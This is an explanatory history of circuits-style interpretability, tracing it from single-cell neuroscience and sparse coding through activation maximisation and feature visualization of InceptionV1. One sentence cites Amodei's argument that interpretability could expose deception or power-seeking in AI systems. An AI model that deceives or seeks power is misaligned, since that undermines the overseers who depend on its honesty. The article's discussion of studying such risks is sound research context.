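# How circuits-style interpretability grew out of feature visualization and neuroscience

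## What circuits-style interpretability is

Circuits-style interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal workings of trained neural networks. Researchers try to find out what the parts of a network represent, then use the connections between those parts to work out how the network gets from its input to its output. This work is needed because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's answers are good, without producing an explanation of what the numbers do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its programme and much of its vocabulary. The essay compared the work to cell biology, which began once microscopes let people see cells.

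### Neurons, layers and two kinds of network

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b then outputs

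ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

This output is the neuron's activation. Researchers often describe activations and weights with words from neuroscience. A neuron with a high activation "fires", a positive weight "excites" the neuron it leads to, and a negative weight "inhibits" it.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the raw input, such as the brightness of pixels, and each later layer takes in the activations of earlier ones. A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

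Most of the early circuits work concerned a single image classifier, InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as a record-setting entry in that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of them dog breeds. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron covers only a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position. A wheel detector therefore works anywhere in the picture, and each neuron produces a map of activations for each image. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons if each repeated detector is counted once, a number described in the online journal *Distill* as "still on a scale that a group effort could attack".

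Later work moved to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In the standard description, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the model turns each token into a vector and every layer then adds two things to that vector:

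new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

The attention part has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and contains neurons much like those above. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

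### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel or a curve at a certain angle. For a language model reading the word "dog", Rai and colleagues suggest features such as "animal" and "pet". In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature, and its activation shows how strongly the feature is present. Olah and colleagues define features more generally as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The strength of a feature is then the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by that neuron's weight. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

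A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In one example from 2020, a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its main inputs include earlier features for windows and wheels, and its weights are highest for windows in the upper part of its patch and wheels in the lower part. To use invented numbers, suppose the window and wheel neurons each have an activation of 2 when their object is present and 0 when it is absent. The car neuron has a weight of 0.5 on both windows above and wheels below, and a bias of −1. With both present, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the neuron fires. With only one present, the sum is 0. An upside-down car, with its wheels above and its windows below, gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore follows the rule "windows above and wheels below", which a reader can work out from the weights without running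 the network on any images.

This only works if the reader already knows what the window neuron and the wheel neuron respond to. Olah (2020), in the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, therefore put understanding neurons before understanding weights, and called both steps "not at all easy". This is also why methods for finding out what a neuron responds to came years before the first circuits.

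The same reading works for directions. If W is the table of weights between two adjacent layers, and n₁ and n₂ are directions in those layers, the strength of the connection is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. This is the sum of the weights between all pairs of neurons, each multiplied by the two neurons' shares in their directions. In a convolutional network, the result is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position, so it can show whether a connection is stronger "above" or "below". Work on transformers has since loosened the definition of a circuit, so that its nodes are often whole components, such as attention heads, rather than single features.

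"Feature" has turned out to be the harder word to define. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, considered several definitions. If a feature is a property that people can put into words, then anything a network represents that people do not understand is excluded. If it is any function of the input, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah leaned towards defining features as the independent units into which a network's activations decompose, and Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, adopted a version of this definition. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, still listed the lack of a satisfactory definition among the field's unsolved problems.

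InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats, and cases like it persuaded much of the field to give up on single neurons and look for directions instead. Cammarata, who had helped make that case, reversed position in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the *Zoom In* team had misread its evidence and that most neurons in modern models have one main function, though Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports it with measurements, but Cammarata is a co-author and the work comes from the same company, Goodfire. More independent support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did,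 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How it differs from explanations of inputs and outputs

When the circuits work began, the usual way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map. For a photograph that the network labels "car", the researcher computes how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score for "car", and shades the picture to match. The map may show that the pixels around the wheels mattered, but not whether anything inside the network corresponds to a wheel, how the network combines wheels with windows, or what would happen if the car were upside down. Although the calculation runs through every layer, the map shows only how the input pixels affect the score.

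Bereska and Gavves call such methods attributional. They distinguish these from behavioural methods, which vary the input and record the output, and from concept-based methods, which search a network's activations for high-level concepts such as honesty. Circuits work instead starts from neurons and weights and tries to recover the steps between input and output.

Olah argues for reverse-engineering networks because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of pixels or words, so nobody can understand a network by going through them all. A saliency map avoids this problem by describing the network's behaviour near one image. A programmer who reverse-engineers a compiled program avoids it by reading the code, which is finite and covers every input. Olah proposed treating a network the same way, with the weights as the program and the activations as its variables, and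 warned that this should be at least as difficult as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a compiled program usually began as source code with named variables, whereas nothing guarantees that a trained network's activations divide into meaningful units. Olah grants that the approach depends on finding such a division.

Claims about circuits can be tested. Olah and colleagues pointed out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. In the invented example, setting the weight from wheels to zero should stop the car neuron from firing on any car, because 1 − 1 = 0. If the neuron still fired, the explanation would be wrong. However, a claim about one circuit covers only a very small part of what the network does.

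The wider field is called "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), Olah coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were losing credibility at the time. Its meaning has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses. The strictest requires a claim about causes inside the network, and the loosest covers all interpretability research. "Circuits" is still the more precise word for explanations built from features and their connections.

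### Who did the work

Chris Olah began this line of research at Google Brain and continued it at OpenAI, where attempts to explain neurons through their weights started in 2018. The results appeared in *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021 as a "thread", a series of short articles open to comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could join the discussion channel. According to Olah's 2020 slides, it had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons quite well.

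Olah then left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others to found the AI company Anthropic. Amodei recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the founders made interpretability central to the company and began applying it to language models, with the first results in 2021. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also had interpretability teams, and start-ups, nonprofits, universities and independent researchers have joined the field.

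When circuits researchers moved from vision to language, they entered an established field. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a community of language researchers who had been analysing the insides of neural networks since 2016 and had held their own workshop since 2018. Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but in language it largely continued this community's work, and several of its members complained publicly that the new papers ignored that work. This overlap makes it harder to trace where the ideas came from. For instance, language researchers were publishing on sparse representations by 2018, so a technique with roots in neuroscience could have reached the circuits researchers through machine learning.

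The largest laboratories now give less priority to the original goal of understanding a network completely. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly useful for safety. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

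### Two questions about its origins

Sharkey claims that circuits-style interpretability inherits "almost every concept, method and standard" from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling thought with networks of simple units. A reader with a neuroscience background objected in the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that some of the parallels would hold for any science. Neuroscientists switch off neurons to see what changes, but practically every experimental field alters something and observes the result. Many of the shared ideas also date from decades when psychology, neuroscience and AI overlapped so much that it is hard to tell which field they came from. Similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of borrowing, and it helps to ask what exactly passed from one field to the other. There are four kinds of borrowing to look for.

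The lightest borrowing is vocabulary. Olah and colleagues took the term "circuit motif", a pattern that recurs in many circuits, from systems biology. Biologists have a systematic technique for finding motifs in graphs with few connections. It had not been carried over to neural networks, where connections are dense, and Olah asks in his slides whether anything similar could work there.

More substantially, circuits-style interpretability also borrows methods from neuroscience. To check that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, *Zoom In* plots their responses to artificial curves at many orientations. It describes these plots, called tuning curves, as a classic method of visual neuroscience.

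Sometimes interpretability borrowed an idea that made a step possible. The main candidate is sparse coding, which describes each signal as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Sharkey traces the dictionary methods of 2022 and 2023 back to 1996 work on sparse coding by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Influences of this kind matter most and are the hardest to establish, because they depend on whether interpretability researchers would have arrived at the same idea without help.

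Influence through people and their advice is the easiest to trace, usually in a paper's acknowledgements. Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, brought tuning curves to *Zoom In* through his advice. *Zoom In* thanks him for pressing the team in 2019 about their failure to use tuning curves, and credits his criticism with making the work much stronger.

The other historical question concerns theories of agency, which are general accounts of what it means for a system to have goals, plan and choose. One example is decision theory, which studies how a rational agent should choose. Another is models of trained networks that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, called learned optimisers.

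Worries about what an AI system is trying to achieve have motivated work in mechanistic interpretability, but such a motive does not by itself count as a debt of any of the four kinds, because it can lead someone into a field without supplying any of the concepts or techniques used there. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many of the people who took up the work did so because they believed advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Amodei argues for it partly because it could expose deception or power-seeking in AI systems.

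## What neuroscientists had learned about single cells and sparse codes, 1959 to 2005

Neuroscientists were asking what individual brain cells respond to long before anyone asked the same about the units of an image classifier. They put a fine electrode next to a living cell, showed the animal different things and recorded the cell's electrical impulses. The best-known early results are in Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959). This work gave later researchers a way to study single units and, less directly, led to the design of the networks that circuits researchers would analyze.

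### Recording from the cat's visual cortex

Hubel and Wiesel anaesthetised 24 cats, kept their eyes still with a muscle relaxant, and lowered a sharpened tungsten wire into the striate cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, to record from single cells. They shone spots of light into the eyes, usually for about a second, and marked on paper where the light made a cell fire more and where it made the cell fire less. The marked region is the cell's receptive field, the part of the retina (or of the scene in front of the animal) where light can change the cell's firing. They recorded from several hundred cells but studied only 45 thoroughly, because each took two to nine hours.

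Stephen Kuffler showed in 1953 that cells in the cat's retina have round receptive fields. Light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. Such cells respond well to round spots, but the first cortical cells that Hubel and Wiesel tested with spots did not respond. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how they solved this problem in 1958. After hours of recording from one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into the instrument that projected light into the eye, and the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint straight shadow cast by the edge of the slide, not to the dot.

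The maps explained this behaviour. In the cortex, the exciting and inhibiting areas lay side by side in long parallel strips. With invented numbers, such a cell might weight nine patches of its receptive field like this:

| left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 |

A vertical bar of light on the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal bar across the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and light over the whole grid also gives 0. One cell in the 1959 paper behaved this way. It fired strongly for a vertical slit of light, weakly for a small spot in the centre, and not at all for a horizontal slit or a large spot covering everything. The calculation is the same weighted sum that an artificial neuron performs.

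As Hubel and Wiesel turned the slit towards the vertical, the cell began to respond, and its response rose quickly to a maximum. The peak of the resulting tuning curve marks the cell's preferred orientation, meaning the one that makes it fire most. For many cells, tilting the slit 5 to 10 degrees away from the peak greatly weakened or abolished the response.

### Simple cells, complex cells and a proposed circuit

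Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, extended the work to 303 cells in 40 more cats. They classed 233 cells as simple, meaning that a map of the cell's responses to small spots of light could roughly predict its responses to other shapes. That count is somewhat uncertain because they studied 117 of these cells mainly with moving stimuli and conceded that some might have proved complex on closer study.

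The other 70 cells were complex. A complex cell also needs a line or edge at the right angle, but it responds to one almost anywhere in its receptive field. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region about 16 degrees long. A single weighted sum cannot explain these responses. If a bar in one place and a bar beside it each give a positive sum, a bar covering both must give a larger one, but another complex cell responded less as the bar grew wider.

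Hubel and Wiesel proposed a circuit to explain both types. A simple cell would receive signals from a row of cells with round receptive fields, so a bar lying along the row would excite them all at once. A complex cell would receive signals from several simple cells that share an orientation but have receptive fields in slightly different positions. A bar at that orientation anywhere in the area would excite at least one of these simple cells, which would be enough to make the complex cell fire.

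They had not observed these connections. They wrote that one would ideally examine the receptive field of every cell feeding into a given cortical cell, but they judged the available techniques "hopelessly inadequate" for that. Their indirect evidence was that cells with the same preferred orientation sit together in columns running down through the cortex, where the proposed circuit would need them to be. They called the scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally.

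Sharkey speculates in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that neuroscientists have mostly studied neurons' activity, and rarely the strengths of their connections, because those strengths are so hard to measure in living tissue. The 1962 paper therefore gave later researchers a model of a circuit explanation, but no method for deriving one from the connections. Artificial networks don't have this measurement problem, because a researcher can look up every weight.

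Hubel and Wiesel searched for complex cells' preferred stimuli by trial and error, because small spots told them little about these cells. One cell responded weakly or not at all to everything they projected, but fired vigorously when they held a black rectangle, such as a piece of tape, against the bright screen. They recognised that the best stimulus tried so far might be more or less complex than the cell's true best stimulus. Sharkey likens their approach to the common practice of listing the images in a dataset that most strongly activate an artificial neuron. That practice carries the same risk, because the dataset may not contain the image that would activate the neuron most strongly.

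### From the cat to convolutional networks

Hubel and Wiesel also imagined a cell of still higher order that took input from many complex cells. It could recognise a whole shape in different positions, so the brain would not need thousands of separate detectors for that shape. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima published a similar computer model, the neocognitron. It alternates layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", named after simple and complex cells. The S-cells in one group all detect the same pattern, each at its own position, and a C-cell fires if any S-cell in a small neighbourhood does. Each later pair of layers does the same with the previous pair's output, so detectors for lines can feed detectors for corners, and eventually detectors for handwritten digits.

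In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network that shared weights across positions, using backpropagation, now the standard method for calculating how to change each weight to reduce errors. InceptionV1 and other convolutional networks descend from this line of work. Their neurons cover small patches, tolerate small shifts and combine simpler patterns into larger ones partly because their designers arranged the layers that way. Circuits researchers later noted that these properties resembled those of visual cortex, partly because an engineer had copied them from it.

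Training, rather than the network's design, determines whether a neuron in an early layer responds to an edge at 30 degrees or to something no neuroscientist has ever recorded. A similarity to the brain in what neurons detect is therefore more informative than a similarity in design. It doesn't necessarily mean that the network works like a brain, because photographs full of edges may push very different learning systems towards edge detectors.

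### One cell for one thing

If each stage combines the results of the previous one, the last stage might contain a cell for a single familiar object. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that two neuroscientists suggested this in the 1960s. Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells that code categories of objects, and Jerome Lettvin described a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother. The idea became known as the "grandmother cell", a name often used mockingly.

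Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) gave a more careful version, which he called a neuron doctrine. Barlow proposed that perception depends on a fairly small number of active high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as what a word names. Several of these cells together describe a scene, much as several words make up a sentence, and faster firing signals greater certainty that what the cell stands for is present. He also held that the senses are organised to describe the world as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible.

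The most striking evidence came from people with epilepsy, whose doctors sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain for clinical reasons. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record single cells in these patients. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that some cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, respond to one person across very different pictures. The most famous cell fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people and places, according to *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices*. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry, including some of her masked as Catwoman, and to her written name.

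Later recordings extended the finding to speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her name, both written and spoken. The cell also responded, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. OpenAI researchers later compared neurons in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, with cells of this kind.

"Grandmother cell" overstates how exclusive these cells are. The Aniston cell did not fire when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt, but it responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *A theory of the brain* lists one cell that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to a spider and a snake. Even a cell that seems selective across 87 test pictures might respond to many things the patient was never shown.

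*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* points out that the limited set of pictures could also hide selective cells, since a cell that didn't respond might have proved selective for something the researchers didn't show. In that study, 314 units responded to exactly one of the pictures, and 86 of them, a little over a quarter, also responded to the matching written name.

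These recordings come from a memory region, so they are a poor guide to the visual areas that convolutional networks resemble. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) summarise evidence that graded responses are common in the neocortex, especially in its visual areas. A cell there may respond to many objects to different degrees, and the differences help to tell the objects apart.

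### Codes spread over many cells

Graded responses fit a rival view, in which a thing corresponds to a pattern of activity across many cells and each cell takes part in many patterns. The connectionists Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued for such distributed representations in 1986. One advantage is capacity. Ten neurons can represent ten things if each neuron stands for one thing, but ten neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Similar things can also have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the other. The drawback is that a single neuron's activity means little by itself, and two patterns shown at once may form a mixture that is hard to separate.

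Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 how to combine patterns without losing them. To represent "the cat chases the dog", give the cat and the dog a vector each, f₁ and f₂, and give the roles of chaser and chased a vector each, r₁ and r₂. Then add two tables of products:

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ.

If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying T by r₁ gives back exactly f₁, the cat, and multiplying it by r₂ gives back the dog. T therefore stores both facts in the same set of numbers. Sharkey cites this work for the idea that a network can add representations on top of one another. This idea became central to circuits research after 2022. Smolensky and Hinton are part of the history of AI at least as much as of neuroscience.

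Neuroscientists also found that many cells, especially in the prefrontal cortex, respond to mixtures of variables, such as a certain picture under a certain task rule. This is called mixed selectivity, and Sharkey dates the first observations to perhaps 1998. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that it makes a brain more flexible. Suppose a later neuron should fire when exactly one of A and B is present. If one cell signals A and another signals B, no weighted sum of the two with a threshold can produce this response. Adding a third cell C that fires only when both are present makes it possible, because A + B − 2C equals 1 when only one is present and 0 when both or neither are.

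Sharkey treats mixed selectivity as neuroscience's earlier discovery of polysemantic neurons, the artificial neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The two overlap only partly. Cell C detects a conjunction and has one precise meaning, whereas a neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to either one alone. A cell that adds up its responses to unrelated variables is more like a polysemantic neuron.

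### Sparse coding

Sparse coding, which builds each signal from a few dictionary elements, turns Barlow's preference for few active cells into a learning procedure. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, define the best code for an image patch as the one that minimises a cost. Leaving out a constant that rescales each coefficient, the cost is

‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

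I is the patch, written as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each φᵢ is a small picture, one element of a dictionary, and aᵢ is the amount of that element in the code. In the comparison with the brain, aᵢ stands for the activity of one cell. The first term adds up the squared differences between the patch and its reconstruction, so it is larger when the code loses more information. The second term increases with activity, and λ sets how much sparseness counts relative to accuracy.

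The function S has to be smaller for one strong coefficient than for several moderate ones. The absolute value |a| meets this requirement. For example, the codes (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same sum of squares, 25, but the absolute values add up to 5 for the first and 7 for the second. Olshausen and Field also tried log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²), with similar results. In statistical terms, S corresponds to a prior belief that most coefficients are close to zero.

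Learning alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, the program finds the coefficients that minimize the objective for each patch. It then shifts each element slightly toward what the reconstructions missed, in proportion to how active that element was. The program also adjusts the elements' lengths, because otherwise it could shrink the second term without making the code sparser, by making every φᵢ huge and every aᵢ tiny.

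In the main experiment of *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They began with 192 random elements for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the dictionary stabilized after about 400,000 patches. Most elements had become short strips of light and dark, each with its own position, angle and scale. To compare them with real cells, they measured each coefficient's response to single spots at every position, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done with cats. The resulting maps looked like the receptive fields of simple cells but were somewhat stubbier, on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times in the cortex.

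Earlier attempts had used principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Its components spread across the whole image patch, and most did not resemble any known receptive field. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which do not reveal edges. Olshausen and Field note that scrambled images with the same pairwise statistics give components that look identical. They also tested sparse coding on artificial images built from known elements, and the program recovered those elements. The same check is not possible for a brain or a trained network, because nobody knows the right answer.

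The match does not prove that the cortex minimises this objective function. Related methods that imposed sparseness soon produced similar elements, and *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* points out that early convolutional networks were learning their filters from images before 1996. Olshausen and Field attributed the result to the localised, oriented structure of natural images. They did not explain why some simple cells respond to only one direction of movement, or how complex cells arise.

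Sparse coding also works when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more elements than the data have dimensions. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski explain that having more elements lets each one specialise in a narrower feature. The same input then has many possible codes, and the sparseness term determines which one is used. For example, the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) has three elements in two dimensions. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, with coefficients whose absolute values total 2, or about 1.41 times the third, with a total of 1.41. The sparseness term favours the second code because its total is smaller.

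Choosing among overlapping elements in this way makes the coefficients a nonlinear function of the input. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field suggest that this could explain why the responses of real simple cells depart slightly from a weighted sum. Lewicki and Sejnowski found that the 1996 algorithm tended to break down when there was little noise or the dictionary was very large, and they proposed a more robust one. Encoding 64-sample segments of speech took 2.19 bits per sample with their learned dictionary of 128 elements, compared with 3.86 for a standard sine-wave dictionary of the same size.

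Sparse autoencoders later made the same trade-off between accuracy and sparseness on the activations of language models. Sharkey suggests that superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, may also go back to the 1997 paper. Both pack many directions into a space with fewer dimensions, but neurons play a different role in each. For Olshausen and Field, the space is the image, and the directions correspond to cells, which outnumber the image's dimensions. In superposition, the neurons form the space, and the directions are features.

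## Making images that show what a neuron responds to, 2009 to 2019

Hubel and Wiesel looked for a cell's preferred stimulus by trying one thing after another. With an artificial neuron, a computer can calculate how to change an image to raise the neuron's activation, and repeat the process until the image excites the neuron strongly. Researchers call this activation maximisation. It is the usual method of feature visualization, which means making pictures of what the parts of a network respond to. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation eleven years before the first circuits articles.

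### Climbing towards a higher activation

The method relies on the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel. Each number gives the rate at which the neuron's activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights. Activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels:

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
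2. Run the network on x and record the neuron's activation, a(x).
3. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient, ∂a/∂x.
4. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation hardly rises any more.

Take an invented neuron that sees two pixels and outputs 2x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (2, −1). If the pixels start at 0.3 and 0.5, the activation is 0.1. With η = 0.1, the pixels become 0.5 and 0.4, and the activation rises to 0.6. More extreme pixels would keep raising it forever, so the method needs a limit. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step so that its overall magnitude matched the average in the training data. Later researchers usually subtracted a penalty instead and maximised

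a(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is larger for images with unwanted properties, such as extreme pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of network, using handwritten digits and patches of 12 by 12 pixels from Olshausen and Field's nature photographs. For each neuron, they started from nine different noise images. In the third layer, most starts ended in roughly the same pattern, though a neuron's response could easily have had many separate peaks. That pattern also tended to excite its own neuron much more than other neurons. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the starts no longer led to the same pattern, and the team suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

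### From small patches to photographs

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They maximised the score for a whole category while penalising the sum of the squared pixel values. They used the raw score rather than the probability that the network computes from all the scores, because lowering the other categories' scores can raise the probability of "goose" even if its own score stays the same.

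The same paper proposed saliency maps, which use the same gradient. The researcher computes it once, for an existing photograph, instead of following it for many steps to make a new image.

A single best image doesn't show how much the input can vary and still excite the neuron. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) raised this objection in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and worked from real photographs instead. They ran a photograph through the network, set every activation in a layer to zero except one, and approximately reversed the network's operations to project that activation back to the pixels. The result shows which parts of the photograph produced the activation. They did this for the nine photographs that most excited each detector. One detector's photographs seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

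Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of photographs with a grey square. When the square hid the structure shown in a projection, the detector's activity dropped sharply, direct evidence that the structure mattered. The projections also revealed poor filters in the first layers of an earlier prize-winning network, and using smaller filters at closer intervals improved its accuracy. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the reverse procedure used to make the projections is almost the same calculation as the gradient, differing only in how it treats the ReLU.

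### DeepDream

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced activation maximisation to the public in June 2015 in a Google blog post, *Inceptionism*. They started from noise and changed the image to make a network classify it as a banana. This did not work well until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells also included muscular arms, perhaps because none of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without someone holding it.

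They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected, a technique that became known as DeepDream. Its objective is the sum of the squared activations in the layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so an activation of 10 gets ten times the weight of an activation of 1. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird therefore becomes more like a bird, which activates the bird detectors more strongly at the next step. Lower layers produced strokes and ornaments, while higher ones produced whole animals and buildings.

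### Why the images turn to noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied these techniques to every channel of InceptionV1 (a channel is one detector repeated at every position). They made most of their images by maximising the activation of a whole channel. Much of the article deals with the problem that, without restrictions, the method produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that still excite the neuron strongly.

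A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 adjustable numbers, so changes too small to notice can add up. If each change raised a neuron's activation by 0.0001, together they would raise it by about 15. The same effect makes it possible to create adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that cause a network to misclassify them.

The network's design adds to the noise. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, covering pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. The filter covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If its weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at pixels 3 and 5, and following it produces stripes, or a checkerboard in two dimensions. *Feature Visualization* treats this as an important part of the explanation but says the noise is not fully understood.

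One remedy is to penalise rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 changes three times and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 only once, so the second gets a smaller penalty. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, which are rapid changes too.

Before each step, the program randomly moves, rotates and resizes the image slightly. A checkerboard that excites the neuron only when it lines up exactly with the filters loses its effect after a small shift, while a shape such as a dog's ear can still excite the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, resized them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again by up to 8 pixels, in each of 2,560 steps.

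Researchers also changed which numbers the program adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from gradual shading to rapid alternation, and a Fourier parametrisation stores the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel. The program scales the waves so that the strengths of rapid ones change more slowly, and treats colours in a similar way to remove the correlations between them. The objective and the image that would score highest stay the same, but the program searches differently and usually stops at a better-looking image. It was unclear whether this change only made the search faster or also led it to different local maxima.

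The strongest remedy is a learned prior, a second network that has learned what photographs look like. The program searches only among images this network can generate. The results look the most realistic, but a viewer can no longer tell which details come from the neuron and which from the second network. In general, stronger restrictions make the images easier to recognise but weaker as evidence about the neuron.

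### Neurons with several triggers

Even a clear image may show only one of the things that excite a neuron. *Feature Visualization* therefore made several images at once and added a term that rewarded them for differing. For each image, the program builds a table G whose entry for detectors i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢaⱼ,

summed over all positions in a layer. The table records which detectors are active together but not where. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the images' tables, so it is higher when the images contain different combinations of patterns.

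One neuron's ordinary visualization showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron turned out to respond to several kinds of ball.

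The diverse images for the neuron that later became the standard example of polysemanticity showed cats, foxes and cars. A single image could have hidden this mixture. The diversity term can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, because they make the images differ. Researchers therefore still had to check the pictures against photographs.

### From single neurons to directions

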